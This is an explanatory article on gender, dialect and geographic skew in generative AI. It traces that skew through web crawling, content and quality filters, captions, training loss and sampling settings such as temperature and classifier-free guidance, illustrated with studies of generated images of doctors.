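# Training-data bias in generative AI: where it comes from, what it does, and what it shows about AI agency

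## What a generative model is and what bias in it means

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or video. Its core is a model, a very large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the output resembles the examples in its training data. People made, collected and selected those examples, so the data has a slant before training begins, and a model tends to reproduce that slant. If a user asks an image generator for a doctor without describing the person, men may outnumber women ten to one over a few hundred pictures.

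Researchers often call this training-data bias, although it still has to be shown that the training data is the cause. Does the skew come from the data, the training or the settings of the finished product? How far can anyone trace an output's skew back to particular data? And what does the answer show about whose choices an output expresses? Some writers hold that they are the choices of the people who supplied the data, built the system or typed the request, while others hold that the system contributes enough of its own to count as having some form of agency.

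### How a language model produces text

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, or p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …, where w₁ is the first token and the bar means "given".

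A model completing the sentence "The doctor took off" might give "his" a probability of 0.5 and "her" 0.2 (invented figures). The sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so the gap comes from patterns the model learned in training. If the model picks "his", that word becomes part of the context for every later token, so the doctor will probably remain a man for the rest of the story.

### How an image model turns noise into a picture

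Most image generators use a method called diffusion. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, call it the dominant approach to high-quality image generation and set out the version behind their own model. During training, a program takes a captioned picture and mixes it with random noise:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The model receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and estimates ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1, gets the model's estimate, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats until t reaches 0. The result is a picture of the sort that went with similar captions in training, not an original recovered from the noise.

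The user's text guides every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes this to cross-attention layers, parts of the network where features of the half-formed image interact with features of the text. Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download, saves computation by running the whole process on a compressed version of the image.

The starting noise and the model's learned associations together determine whatever the prompt leaves open. "A portrait of a doctor" does not mention gender, but the picture has to show a particular person. Different noise produces a different doctor, so a single picture is weak evidence of what the model tends to produce. Researchers therefore generate hundreds of pictures from one prompt and count how often a trait appears. The counts describe the model's default output for that prompt, meaning what it produces when the prompt leaves a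 trait unstated.

### The stages of building a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these systems in stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet. They then clean it, delete duplicates and filter out material they consider harmful, and each of these steps changes what the model can learn.

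The next and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with a broad range of information and associations, including associations between occupations and kinds of people.

In post-training, developers train the base model further, either on smaller, selected sets of examples or with rewards for outputs that people prefer. Xu and colleagues, for instance, had human raters score portraits partly on facial attractiveness, trained a scoring model on those ratings, and trained the image generator to earn higher scores. A preference about faces can therefore enter a model after pretraining.

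When a company turns the model into a product, it can add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's request and usually hidden from the user. An image service can similarly add hidden wording to a request. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025), a study of hospital staff in AI images, excluded closed products such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 because they hide this added text and may change it without notice.

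The user prompt, the request itself, comes last. Its wording can change the result a lot even when it does not mention gender. Vandewiele and colleagues found that the model FLUX.1-dev produced men in 5% of pictures when asked for a "beautiful" portrait of a surgeon and in 67% when asked for a "corporate" one.

Since a skew can enter at any of these points, a lopsided set of pictures does not by itself convict the training data.

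### Two meanings of "bias"

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) defines statistical bias as the gap between an estimate's average value and the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense, but it isn't unfair to anyone. In ordinary speech, bias usually means unfairness, which depends on a norm as well as a measured difference. The same paper notes that people do not normally call a preference for apples over pears an implicit bias, because no norm requires anyone to like the two equally.

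An output can be biased in one sense and not in the other. A model that draws too many red apples and too few green ones departs from the real harvest, but hardly anyone would object. A model can also match reality exactly and still be open to criticism. *New Job, New Gender* (2024) argues that if men and women do not have equal access to education and jobs, the gender imbalance in a profession is partly a product of unfairness, and software that mimics the imbalance passes the unfairness on.

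*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) treats bias as a choice influenced by information from before the situation at hand, so it counts every language model as biased by construction. On this view, we should ask which biases are harmful. That seems right as far as it goes, since a model with no learned preference among next tokens would produce gibberish. But to argue that a bias is harmful, we still need to know what it departs from and by how much.

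A workable convention is to use "bias" only for a measurable, systematic departure of outputs from a stated baseline, and to argue about fairness separately. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the share of generated images that show some attribute minus the share in a reference distribution, so the measured bias depends on which reference is chosen.

### Pictures of doctors against three baselines

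Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. The model is old, but its training data come from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so outsiders can examine both the training data and the images the model generates. They sampled 500 training images whose captions mention a doctor and found that 40.8% of the people shown were women. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts, used software to sort the faces into women and men, and discarded unclear cases.

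The last three columns of the table give the gap, in percentage points, between the generated pictures and each of three baselines. One baseline is the training images. Another is the workforce, where women made up 39.2% of active doctors in the United States in 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). The third is equal shares, or 50%, which Seshadri and colleagues use when they define bias.

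| Prompt | Women in the pictures | Gap from training images (40.8%) | Gap from US doctors (39.2%) | Gap from equal shares (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of a doctor" | 38.2% | −2.6 | −1.0 | −11.8 |
| "A portrait photo of a doctor" | 8.8% | −32.0 | −30.4 | −41.2 |
| "A photo of a doctor smiling" | 12.6% | −28.2 | −26.6 | −37.4 |
| "A photo of a doctor at work" | 53.4% | +12.6 | +14.2 | +3.4 |

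With about 500 pictures per prompt, chance alone can shift a share by about four percentage points in either direction. The share of women in the "face" pictures is therefore indistinguishable from their share in the training images and in the American workforce, but it is clearly below half. In the "at work" pictures, the share is close to half and above the other two baselines. In the "portrait" and "smiling" pictures, it is far below all three. Whether this model is biased about doctors can be judged only for a specific prompt and baseline.

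Each baseline also involves unstated choices. A workforce baseline depends on the country, and none of the four prompts names one. Women were 50.04% of licensed doctors in the United Kingdom in February 2025, according to *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK*, an announcement by the General Medical Council, which regulates the profession. The "face" pictures show too few women by the British standard. The share of women varies even more by specialty, from 67.2% in pediatrics to 7.0% in orthopedic surgery in the AAMC figures.

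The measured bias also depends on the career stage of the doctors used for comparison. *Generative AI in Medicine* compared the same set of AI pictures, covering 19 specialties, with two groups of real American doctors. Compared with practising physicians, the pictures showed significantly too many women in seven specialties and too few in six. Compared with residents, who are doctors in specialist training, they showed too few women in twelve.

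The training-data baseline depends on which images count as pictures of doctors, and outsiders cannot compute it for most commercial products because the companies do not publish the data. Researchers then compare the model's output with workforce figures instead, which can blur the meaning of "bias amplification". *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), for example, measures amplification against the share of women in American occupations. In the stricter sense, amplification means a skew larger than the one in the training data. A model could reproduce its training data accurately and still exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance, if the data already exaggerated it.

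Equal representation is an ideal that no survey can confirm or refute, and its relevance depends on what a picture is for. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy about the present workforce and equity of representation as separate standards that can conflict. In its sample, 69% of AI-generated eye doctors were men, against 71–73% of real ones in North America, so the pictures were slightly inaccurate in the direction of parity. A reader might welcome that in a recruitment brochure but object to it in an article about who practises ophthalmology today.

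Even if everyone agreed on a baseline, the verdict would differ between AI products. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) used three products to generate 300 pictures each of adult critical care physicians in the summer of 2024. Women made up 27.3% of the real specialists, but 9.3% of those pictured by Midjourney 6.0, 19.7% by Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 78.3% by DALL-E 3. Choi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have adjusted DALL-E 3 to show under-represented groups more often, or that unrepresentative training data may explain the result. The information needed to tell which explanation is right is not public.

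### Representational and allocative harm

Writers who ask whether a bias is harmful usually distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group, or fails to portray it. Allocative harm concerns who gets a job, a loan, a medical treatment or another resource. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) shows how one learned association can lead to both. A system that links leadership with men can leave women out of its pictures of executives, and can contribute to unfair hiring when an employer uses it to choose among applicants.

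Representational harm depends on how people are portrayed as well as how often they appear. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Hartley and Fisher (2025) generated 1,200 pictures of doctors across 30 British specialties. Men made up 82% of the doctors shown, against 47% of recruits to specialist training in England, and neither of the two tools produced a female general practitioner. The women shown tended to have make-up, jewellery and prominent eyes and lips, most noticeably among dermatologists and plastic surgeons. A set with equal numbers of men and women could still portray women this way.

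*Back to the Communities* (2025) adopts a finer classification of five harms. One is quality-of-service harm, where a system works well for one group and poorly for another. A plausible example is chatbots' weaker performance in languages that are scarce in their training data.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate a system's behavior, such as producing a stereotype, from the effect of that behavior in the world, and place representational harm in the effect. On that account, the 8.8% share of women among generated doctors measures behavior. To show harm, a researcher would also need evidence about how the pictures affect the people who see them.

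## How training data come to be skewed

The 40.8% share of women in Stable Diffusion's training images of doctors resulted from a series of steps, and nobody chose it. People took photographs and posted them online, and a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, found some of them. Some sites blocked crawlers, filters deleted part of what was left, and captions determined which of the remaining images were associated with doctors. Every step excludes some material, and some groups lose more of it than others.

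Responsibility for skews in training data varies. Sometimes a developer deletes something on purpose, such as pornography. Sometimes a decision has an unintended side effect, as when a filter against pornography also deletes sex education. Other skews come from the habits of millions of people, without anyone deciding on them.

### What people write and photograph

People tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Researchers use the term reporting bias for the resulting gap between how often something appears in text and how often it occurs in the world. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who described the problem in 2013: news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*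 (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) notes that "people murder" is a more likely word pair than "people breathe", and "green banana" is more likely than "yellow banana".

A model that learns only from text picks up these distortions. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected human judgments of the colors of 521 common objects and compared them with the colors mentioned in text and the colors that language models predicted. The models' predictions matched the text more closely than they matched the human judgments. Models also trained on images did better, so images can supply some of what writers leave out.

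Photographs are a selective record too. A family album probably holds more birthdays than dental appointments, and a hospital's website shows the staff the hospital wants patients to see.

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, and people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies are over-represented in that minority. No one chose this skew, and a developer who copied the entire web would still inherit it.

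### What a crawl reaches

No developer copies the entire web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. It publishes the share of its pages under each type of web address, grouping country endings such as .de and .jp by continent.

| Address ending | Share of pages, 2014 | Share of pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 76.45% | 44.95% |
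| European countries | 4.96% | 29.70% |
| Asian countries | 0.83% | 8.89% |
| South American countries | 0.53% | 2.97% |
| North American countries | 0.96% | 1.59% |
| Countries in Oceania | 0.87% | 1.48% |
| African countries | 0.18% | 0.61% |

The remaining pages have endings such as .org and .edu. The table understates every continent's share, because a .com address could belong to a newspaper in Lagos or one in Chicago. This affects North America most, since American sites rarely use .us. Still, Russia's .ru alone accounts for 4.56% of pages in 2026, more than seven times the total for all African country endings. The crawl has become much more geographically diverse since 2014, but it is still far from matching the distribution of the world's population.

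It is hard to place the pages more exactly. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to label documents by country or territory. They could assign a label to only 25.61% of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections made from Common Crawl. Even the labels they trusted most matched the locale declared on the page in only 41.4% of the cases they could check. Any precise claim about a region's share of training text is therefore based on a minority of the documents.

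News is easier to trace to a country. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.36 billion articles that Common Crawl has gathered since 2016 and identifies a country for 83.4% of them. Fifteen countries supply about 61% of all the articles, and the other 207 together supply 22%.

The imbalance between languages is steeper. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites rather than crawled pages, found that English accounted for 49.7% of the sites whose language it knew at the end of June 2026. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of Common Crawl's official figures for a 2026 crawl, lists 122 language codes with less than 0.1% of pages each. Some belong to dead languages such as Gothic, but Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has only 0.0127% of pages, or about one in 7,900. When a language has so little text, a few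 publishers can supply much of it. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

Part of this skew reflects who publishes online, which no one decided, and part comes from how the crawler works. Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains tend to be under-represented as a side effect, because its crawler follows site owners' restrictions and limits the load on their servers. The organization has also deliberately tried to widen its coverage. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, describes a project begun in October 2024 in which 67 volunteers contributed more than 4,700 non-English addresses as starting points for the crawler. Each address can lead to many pages, but the number of addresses is small compared with a collection of billions.

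### Which sites turn AI crawlers away

A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay out of some or all of the site, but compliance is voluntary. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) found rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, on almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites in July 2025. News publishers use such rules much more often, especially the most reliable ones.

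This pattern drew attention in February 2026 with PSG Consulting and IFPG's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release for a report on training data and politics. The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group did the underlying research, which covered 27 crawlers and 153 American news and political sites. The main result, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Bias* (2026), a write-up of the release, was that sites with very low factual accuracy were about 90% accessible to the crawlers, while sites rated high for factual accuracy were less than 50% accessible.

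A larger academic study supports the direction of that finding. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap has widened quickly since September 2023, when the shares were 23% and 4.6% in archived files. By May 2025, 48% of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3% of misinformation sites.

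The contrast is weaker when measured by how often servers refuse to send pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of ClaudeBot, an Anthropic crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. Under the name of another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The misinformation sites are less open in practice than their stated rules imply, although the difference between the two groups does not vanish.

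Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, found that among 8,082 news domains, those that blocked AI search bots were disproportionately large, factually reliable, and centrist or left-leaning. They excluded bots that gather training data, so their result applies to training only by analogy.

None of these studies examined a training set, and there are two reasons to doubt that the gap carries over in full. A block added in 2024 does not remove the copies that Common Crawl made in 2019, and AI companies pay some publishers for access. Blocking therefore seems likely to push new web data toward less reliable sources, but by how much is unknown. Each publisher deliberately blocks access to its own articles, but the combined effect on what models learn is a side effect that many of those publishers would presumably dislike.

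### What filters remove

A raw web crawl is full of spam, menus, error messages and pornography. Developers filter it because training on all of that would waste computing power and produce a worse model. Nearly everything the filters do starts with a deliberate decision, but the best-documented skews are in what they delete as a side effect.

One of the earliest filters identifies each page's language so that developers can keep the languages they want. Language identification is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* concludes that these errors help to filter them out.

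#### Lists of forbidden words

The classic case of skew caused by filtering is C4, a large English corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 web crawl. They deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual. The rule ignored context, so a single word could remove a page about breast cancer.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the corpus, using software to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the removed documents they examined were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

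Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) included C4 in a study of 12 corpora, *Data Caricatures*. They counted 447,032 documents in African American Language, their term for the dialect, in a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, and 280,604 in the filtered version. The filter removed about 37% of these documents, while the corpus as a whole shrank by roughly 8%.

Both audits depend on the same dialect classifier, which was built for tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Three native speakers checked a sample of the documents it had picked out and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The audits' exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain. The native speakers also judged that about half of the C4 texts that did contain such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker.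 Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect. Even if a developer filtered out none of these pages, a model trained on them could learn a caricature of the dialect.

#### Filters for hateful or toxic text

Developers still use the C4 list, now alongside trained classifiers that score text for toxicity. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the list, a second list of slurs and two classifiers on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The study started with 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, and compared which groups each filter flagged most. Its percentages are therefore shares of flagged sentences, and don't directly measure how likely an ordinary sentence is to be flagged.

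Within that set, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the classifier behind an open corpus called Dolma flagged 8.1% of them and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. Another filter, the list of slurs, flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people slightly less often than those that mentioned cisgender people.

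Numbers this far apart suggest that the cause is the design of particular filters, possibly a few words on one list, more than a bias common to all of them. A developer who picks one filter over another is therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which groups will lose text.

Stranisci and colleagues then asked two linguistics students whether they would delete 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. This result is limited because the sample deliberately over-represented cases where the automated systems disagreed, and only two students judged it. Despite these losses, filtering has a benefit. Earlier research cited in the paper found that toxicity filtering reduces unsafe output, though it somewhat lowers performance on standard tests.

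#### Filters for "quality"

A quality filter needs an example of good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI favored web pages that resembled collections such as Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt such a filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher. The scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim, so the filter was selecting for something other than merit, most plausibly style.

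More recent filters replace the examples with a written definition. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of "educational" web pages, had a large language model grade a sample of pages for educational value. Because running that model on billions of pages would have been too expensive, they trained a much smaller one to imitate its grades and kept the pages that scored at least 3 out of 5. Two models can thus filter the training data for another, with people supplying only the instructions and the cut-off.

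*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether such filters measure educational value or style. A language model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Filters that responded only to content would have scored both versions the same, but all three gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. FineWeb-Edu's filter showed the smallest increase, from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the filter, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten documents passed the cut-off after failing in their original form.

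An automatic rewrite may also tidy up a messy page or alter its content slightly, so style might not explain the whole increase. Even if it does, most decisions stayed the same. Subject matter also affected the scores. Science pages scored among the highest of 26 subject areas, and a corpus filtered this way over-represents the subjects that score well. An educational filter is partly meant to do this, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the resulting model for a subject that scored poorly.

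Part of the problem came from the large model's grades, which were on average 0.77 points higher than the scores human graders gave when they applied the same instructions to 100 documents. The typical gap may be smaller, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

Filtering seems to have a large effect on dialect. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in about 0.03% of FineWeb documents, but in only 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the subset selected for educational content. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts in that dialect and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which suggests that a Wikipedia standard doesn't always work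 against the dialect.

The work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the problem Dodge and Gururangan described persists in open text corpora. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their filtered data, so it is unclear whether they have fixed it.

#### Filters for images

Image collections need a different test, because a web picture often comes with unrelated text. Developers commonly use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match, and discard pairs with low scores. CLIP itself learned from web data, so it can be worse at recognizing some people and situations than others.

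In *Who's in and Who's out?* (2024), Rachel Hong and colleagues examined the effects of CLIP filtering in DataComp, an open project for building image-text datasets. The filtering removed pairs linked to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some groups that were already scarce in the raw data lost a larger share of their pairs than others did, which made the shortage worse. Whoever set the cut-off wanted accurate captions and had no evident reason to exclude any of these groups.

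OpenAI had found a similar side effect when it removed sexual and violent images from the training data of DALL-E 2, an earlier version of its image generator. It reported in 2022 that, after filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions, and "man" only 6% less often. OpenAI said the original images may have shown women in sexualized settings more often than men, or the filter may have been more likely to classify images of women as sexual.

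The company corrected the imbalance by reweighting. It trained another classifier to tell the filtered data from the unfiltered data, then gave extra weight in training to the remaining images that looked most like what the filter had thinned out. This brought the balance of the data closer to what it had been before filtering. Reweighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it cannot restore the deleted ones.

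OpenAI did not intend to remove women from its data, but once its staff had measured the loss, leaving it uncorrected would have been a choice. The same is now true of anyone who applies the C4 word list, whose effects have been public since 2021.

### What captions say and leave out

Image models learn from captioned pictures, so a detail that no caption mentions is hard to request in a prompt. Most captions in LAION, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, are alt text, the short descriptions that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. The writers did not know that their descriptions would be used to train a model.

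Kamath and colleagues used theories of conversation, which hold that people try to be brief, relevant and truthful, to predict what caption writers would leave out. Someone describing a photo is unlikely to write that a cat is to the left of a dog, that there are exactly six cats, or that there are no parrots. The researchers searched several caption collections for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimate that 0.1% of LAION captions describe a position, 1.7% give a count, 0.1% contain a real negation and 0.2% describe what came before or after. For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%.

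Collecting more captions of the same kind does not help much, because the extra writers leave out the same things. Captions translated from other languages did not improve the models' performance on these tasks either. Machine-written captions have the same problem, because the language models that write them learned from people.

The same habit could affect how a collection represents women. If writers use "female doctor" when it seems noteworthy that the doctor is a woman, but just "doctor" for a man, then "doctor" alone will appear mostly with pictures of men, even in a collection with equal numbers of women and men. Kamath and colleagues did not test this, but it fits the pattern they describe.

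Paid caption writers, unlike people who write alt text, receive instructions. For the same photographs, the instructions for two newer collections produced two to three times as many statements about number and position as the instructions for COCO, an older collection. Negation and time hardly appeared until Kamath and colleagues wrote instructions that asked for them. Whoever writes the instructions for a commissioned dataset is therefore responsible for what its captions include and omit, which in alt text is a matter of habit that nobody decided on.

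## How a model learns a skew and can enlarge it

A model learns both what the examples in its training data look like and how often each kind appears. If most doctors in the data are men, most of the doctors a well-trained model generates will be men too. The software that turns the model's probabilities into a picture or text can then make that majority larger.

### Why training copies frequencies

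A training program needs a number for how badly the model fits the data, which it then reduces step by step. For language models this number is the cross-entropy loss:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) · log q(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the data in which x occurs, q(x) is the probability the model gives to x, and the sum covers every possible x. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to something common.

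Suppose a collection holds 10,000 images captioned "a doctor", of which 7,000 show men and 3,000 show women (invented figures), and a model learns only the probability q that such an image shows a man. Its loss is −0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. It is lowest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7, the share of men in the data.

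The same is true for any number of options. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the identity behind it, H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q). H(p) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between model and data and is zero only when the two match exactly. The formula applies to stereotypes in the data just as it does to rules of grammar.

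Real models fall short of this minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. Image generators use a different loss, which measures the error in the model's estimate of the direction from picture to noise. With a perfect estimate and no further adjustments, the pictures generated for a caption would still have the same distribution as the training pictures with that caption.

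Experiments suggest that language models learn social skews early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of several open models from different points in training. It compared pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability, with 50% as the baseline. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, when general language ability was also improving fast. The preference changed little afterward.

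Yahia and colleagues also measured how much more often the words in each pair occurred together in samples of the models' training text than chance would predict. Pairs with a stronger stereotyped link in the text tended to produce a stronger preference in the model. The correlation was absent before training and significant by step 2,000. This fits the idea that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns the rest of the language, although a correlation cannot prove it.

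### From learned probabilities to finished pictures

A model that has correctly learned that 70% of the doctors in its training data are men will still produce different shares of men under different sampling settings. Faithful sampling draws each option with its learned probability, so about 70% of the generated doctors are men.

Many text generators have a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the output more predictable by favoring options that were already likely. At T = 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9. As T approaches zero, the process approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely option.

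Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance instead. At each step the program makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. This makes pictures sharper and closer to the prompt, at the cost of variety. In idealized form, guidance draws pictures x for a caption c in proportion to

p(x) · p(c | x)^w

where p(x) is how common such pictures are overall, p(c | x) is how likely the caption is for that picture, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 this is faithful sampling. Suppose men and women each make up half of all the people in the collection. A picture of a man is then 7/3 times as likely to have the caption "a doctor" as a picture of a woman, and w = 3 cubes that ratio to 343 to 27.

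| How the software chooses | Odds of a man to a woman | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 7 : 3 | 70% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 49 : 9 | 84.5% |
| Guidance with w = 3 | 343 : 27 | 92.7% |
| Always the likeliest option | all men | 100% |

Every row uses the same model and training data, so the increase over 70% comes entirely from settings that people chose to make outputs more predictable or sharper. Later training on human ratings can also make already likely outputs even more likely.

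The guidance figure also depends on the share of men among everyone pictured in the collection. If that share were also 70%, the word "doctor" would carry no information about gender, and guidance would leave the share of male doctors at 70%. If 60% of everyone pictured were women, guidance would raise the share of male doctors from 70% to about 97%.

### Where real systems depart from the arithmetic

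#### Temperature in language models

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so a setting of 0.5 does not square the probability of a whole story. It also makes the most likely words even more likely before the first "he" or "she", and those words affect which pronoun follows.

Measured effects vary. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. Always choosing the most likely token raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. That average could hide larger changes in individual occupations, because choosing tokens this way would push some toward women and others toward men.

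Temperature also has little effect when a model already strongly favors one answer. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), four commercial chatbots guessed the sex of patients, and temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0 made no significant difference overall. At the middle setting, all four labeled every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male. Squaring the probabilities hardly changes a split that is already 100 to 0. Lowering the temperature can have a larger effect on a near-tie, since greedy decoding turns 51 to 49 into 100 to 0. *SPAGBias* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek chat model gave almost equal probabilities to a man and a woman, and that low temperature widened the gap.

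A low temperature can also reduce bias when the unbiased answer is the most likely one, because it makes the model choose that answer more often. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that one of Google's coding models wrote its least biased programs at the lowest temperature tested, while other models showed different patterns.

#### Language models that fill in blanks

Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. The order isn't fixed, so the software has to choose which blanks to fill first. In LLaDA, an open model of this type, the default rule proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. If the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, a proposed "she" is less likely to be kept. Che and colleagues estimate that this rule multiplies the odds of the likelier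 option by about 2.3, which reduces a 40% option to 22%.

The order in which the model fills in words has a separate effect. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a female protagonist in stories about a manager, but under the default rule only 21% of the stories had one. Favoring the likelier option would have produced more women, so it cannot explain this reversal. Che and colleagues found that filling in the words the model was most confident about first tended to produce a context that leaned male before any pronoun appeared. Developers can save time by having the model fill in several words at once, but this made the effect larger. For occupations to which the model gave roughly even odds, the share of men rose from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four.

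#### Guidance in image models

The guidance formula is an approximation. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's default scale of 7.5, the formula would raise the share of men from 70% to 99.8%, but the pictures the model generates are often less one-sided. *What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses earlier mathematical work showing that the real procedure does not generate pictures in the proportions given by the formula.

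Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out exactly what guidance does in a simplified model and checked the predictions on large image generators. They found that guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of picture and concentrates the results around the picture the program would produce if the starting noise were zero everywhere. The concentration has a limit, so variety shrinks but doesn't disappear. Guidance could therefore make pictures of doctors look more alike as well as change the share who are men.

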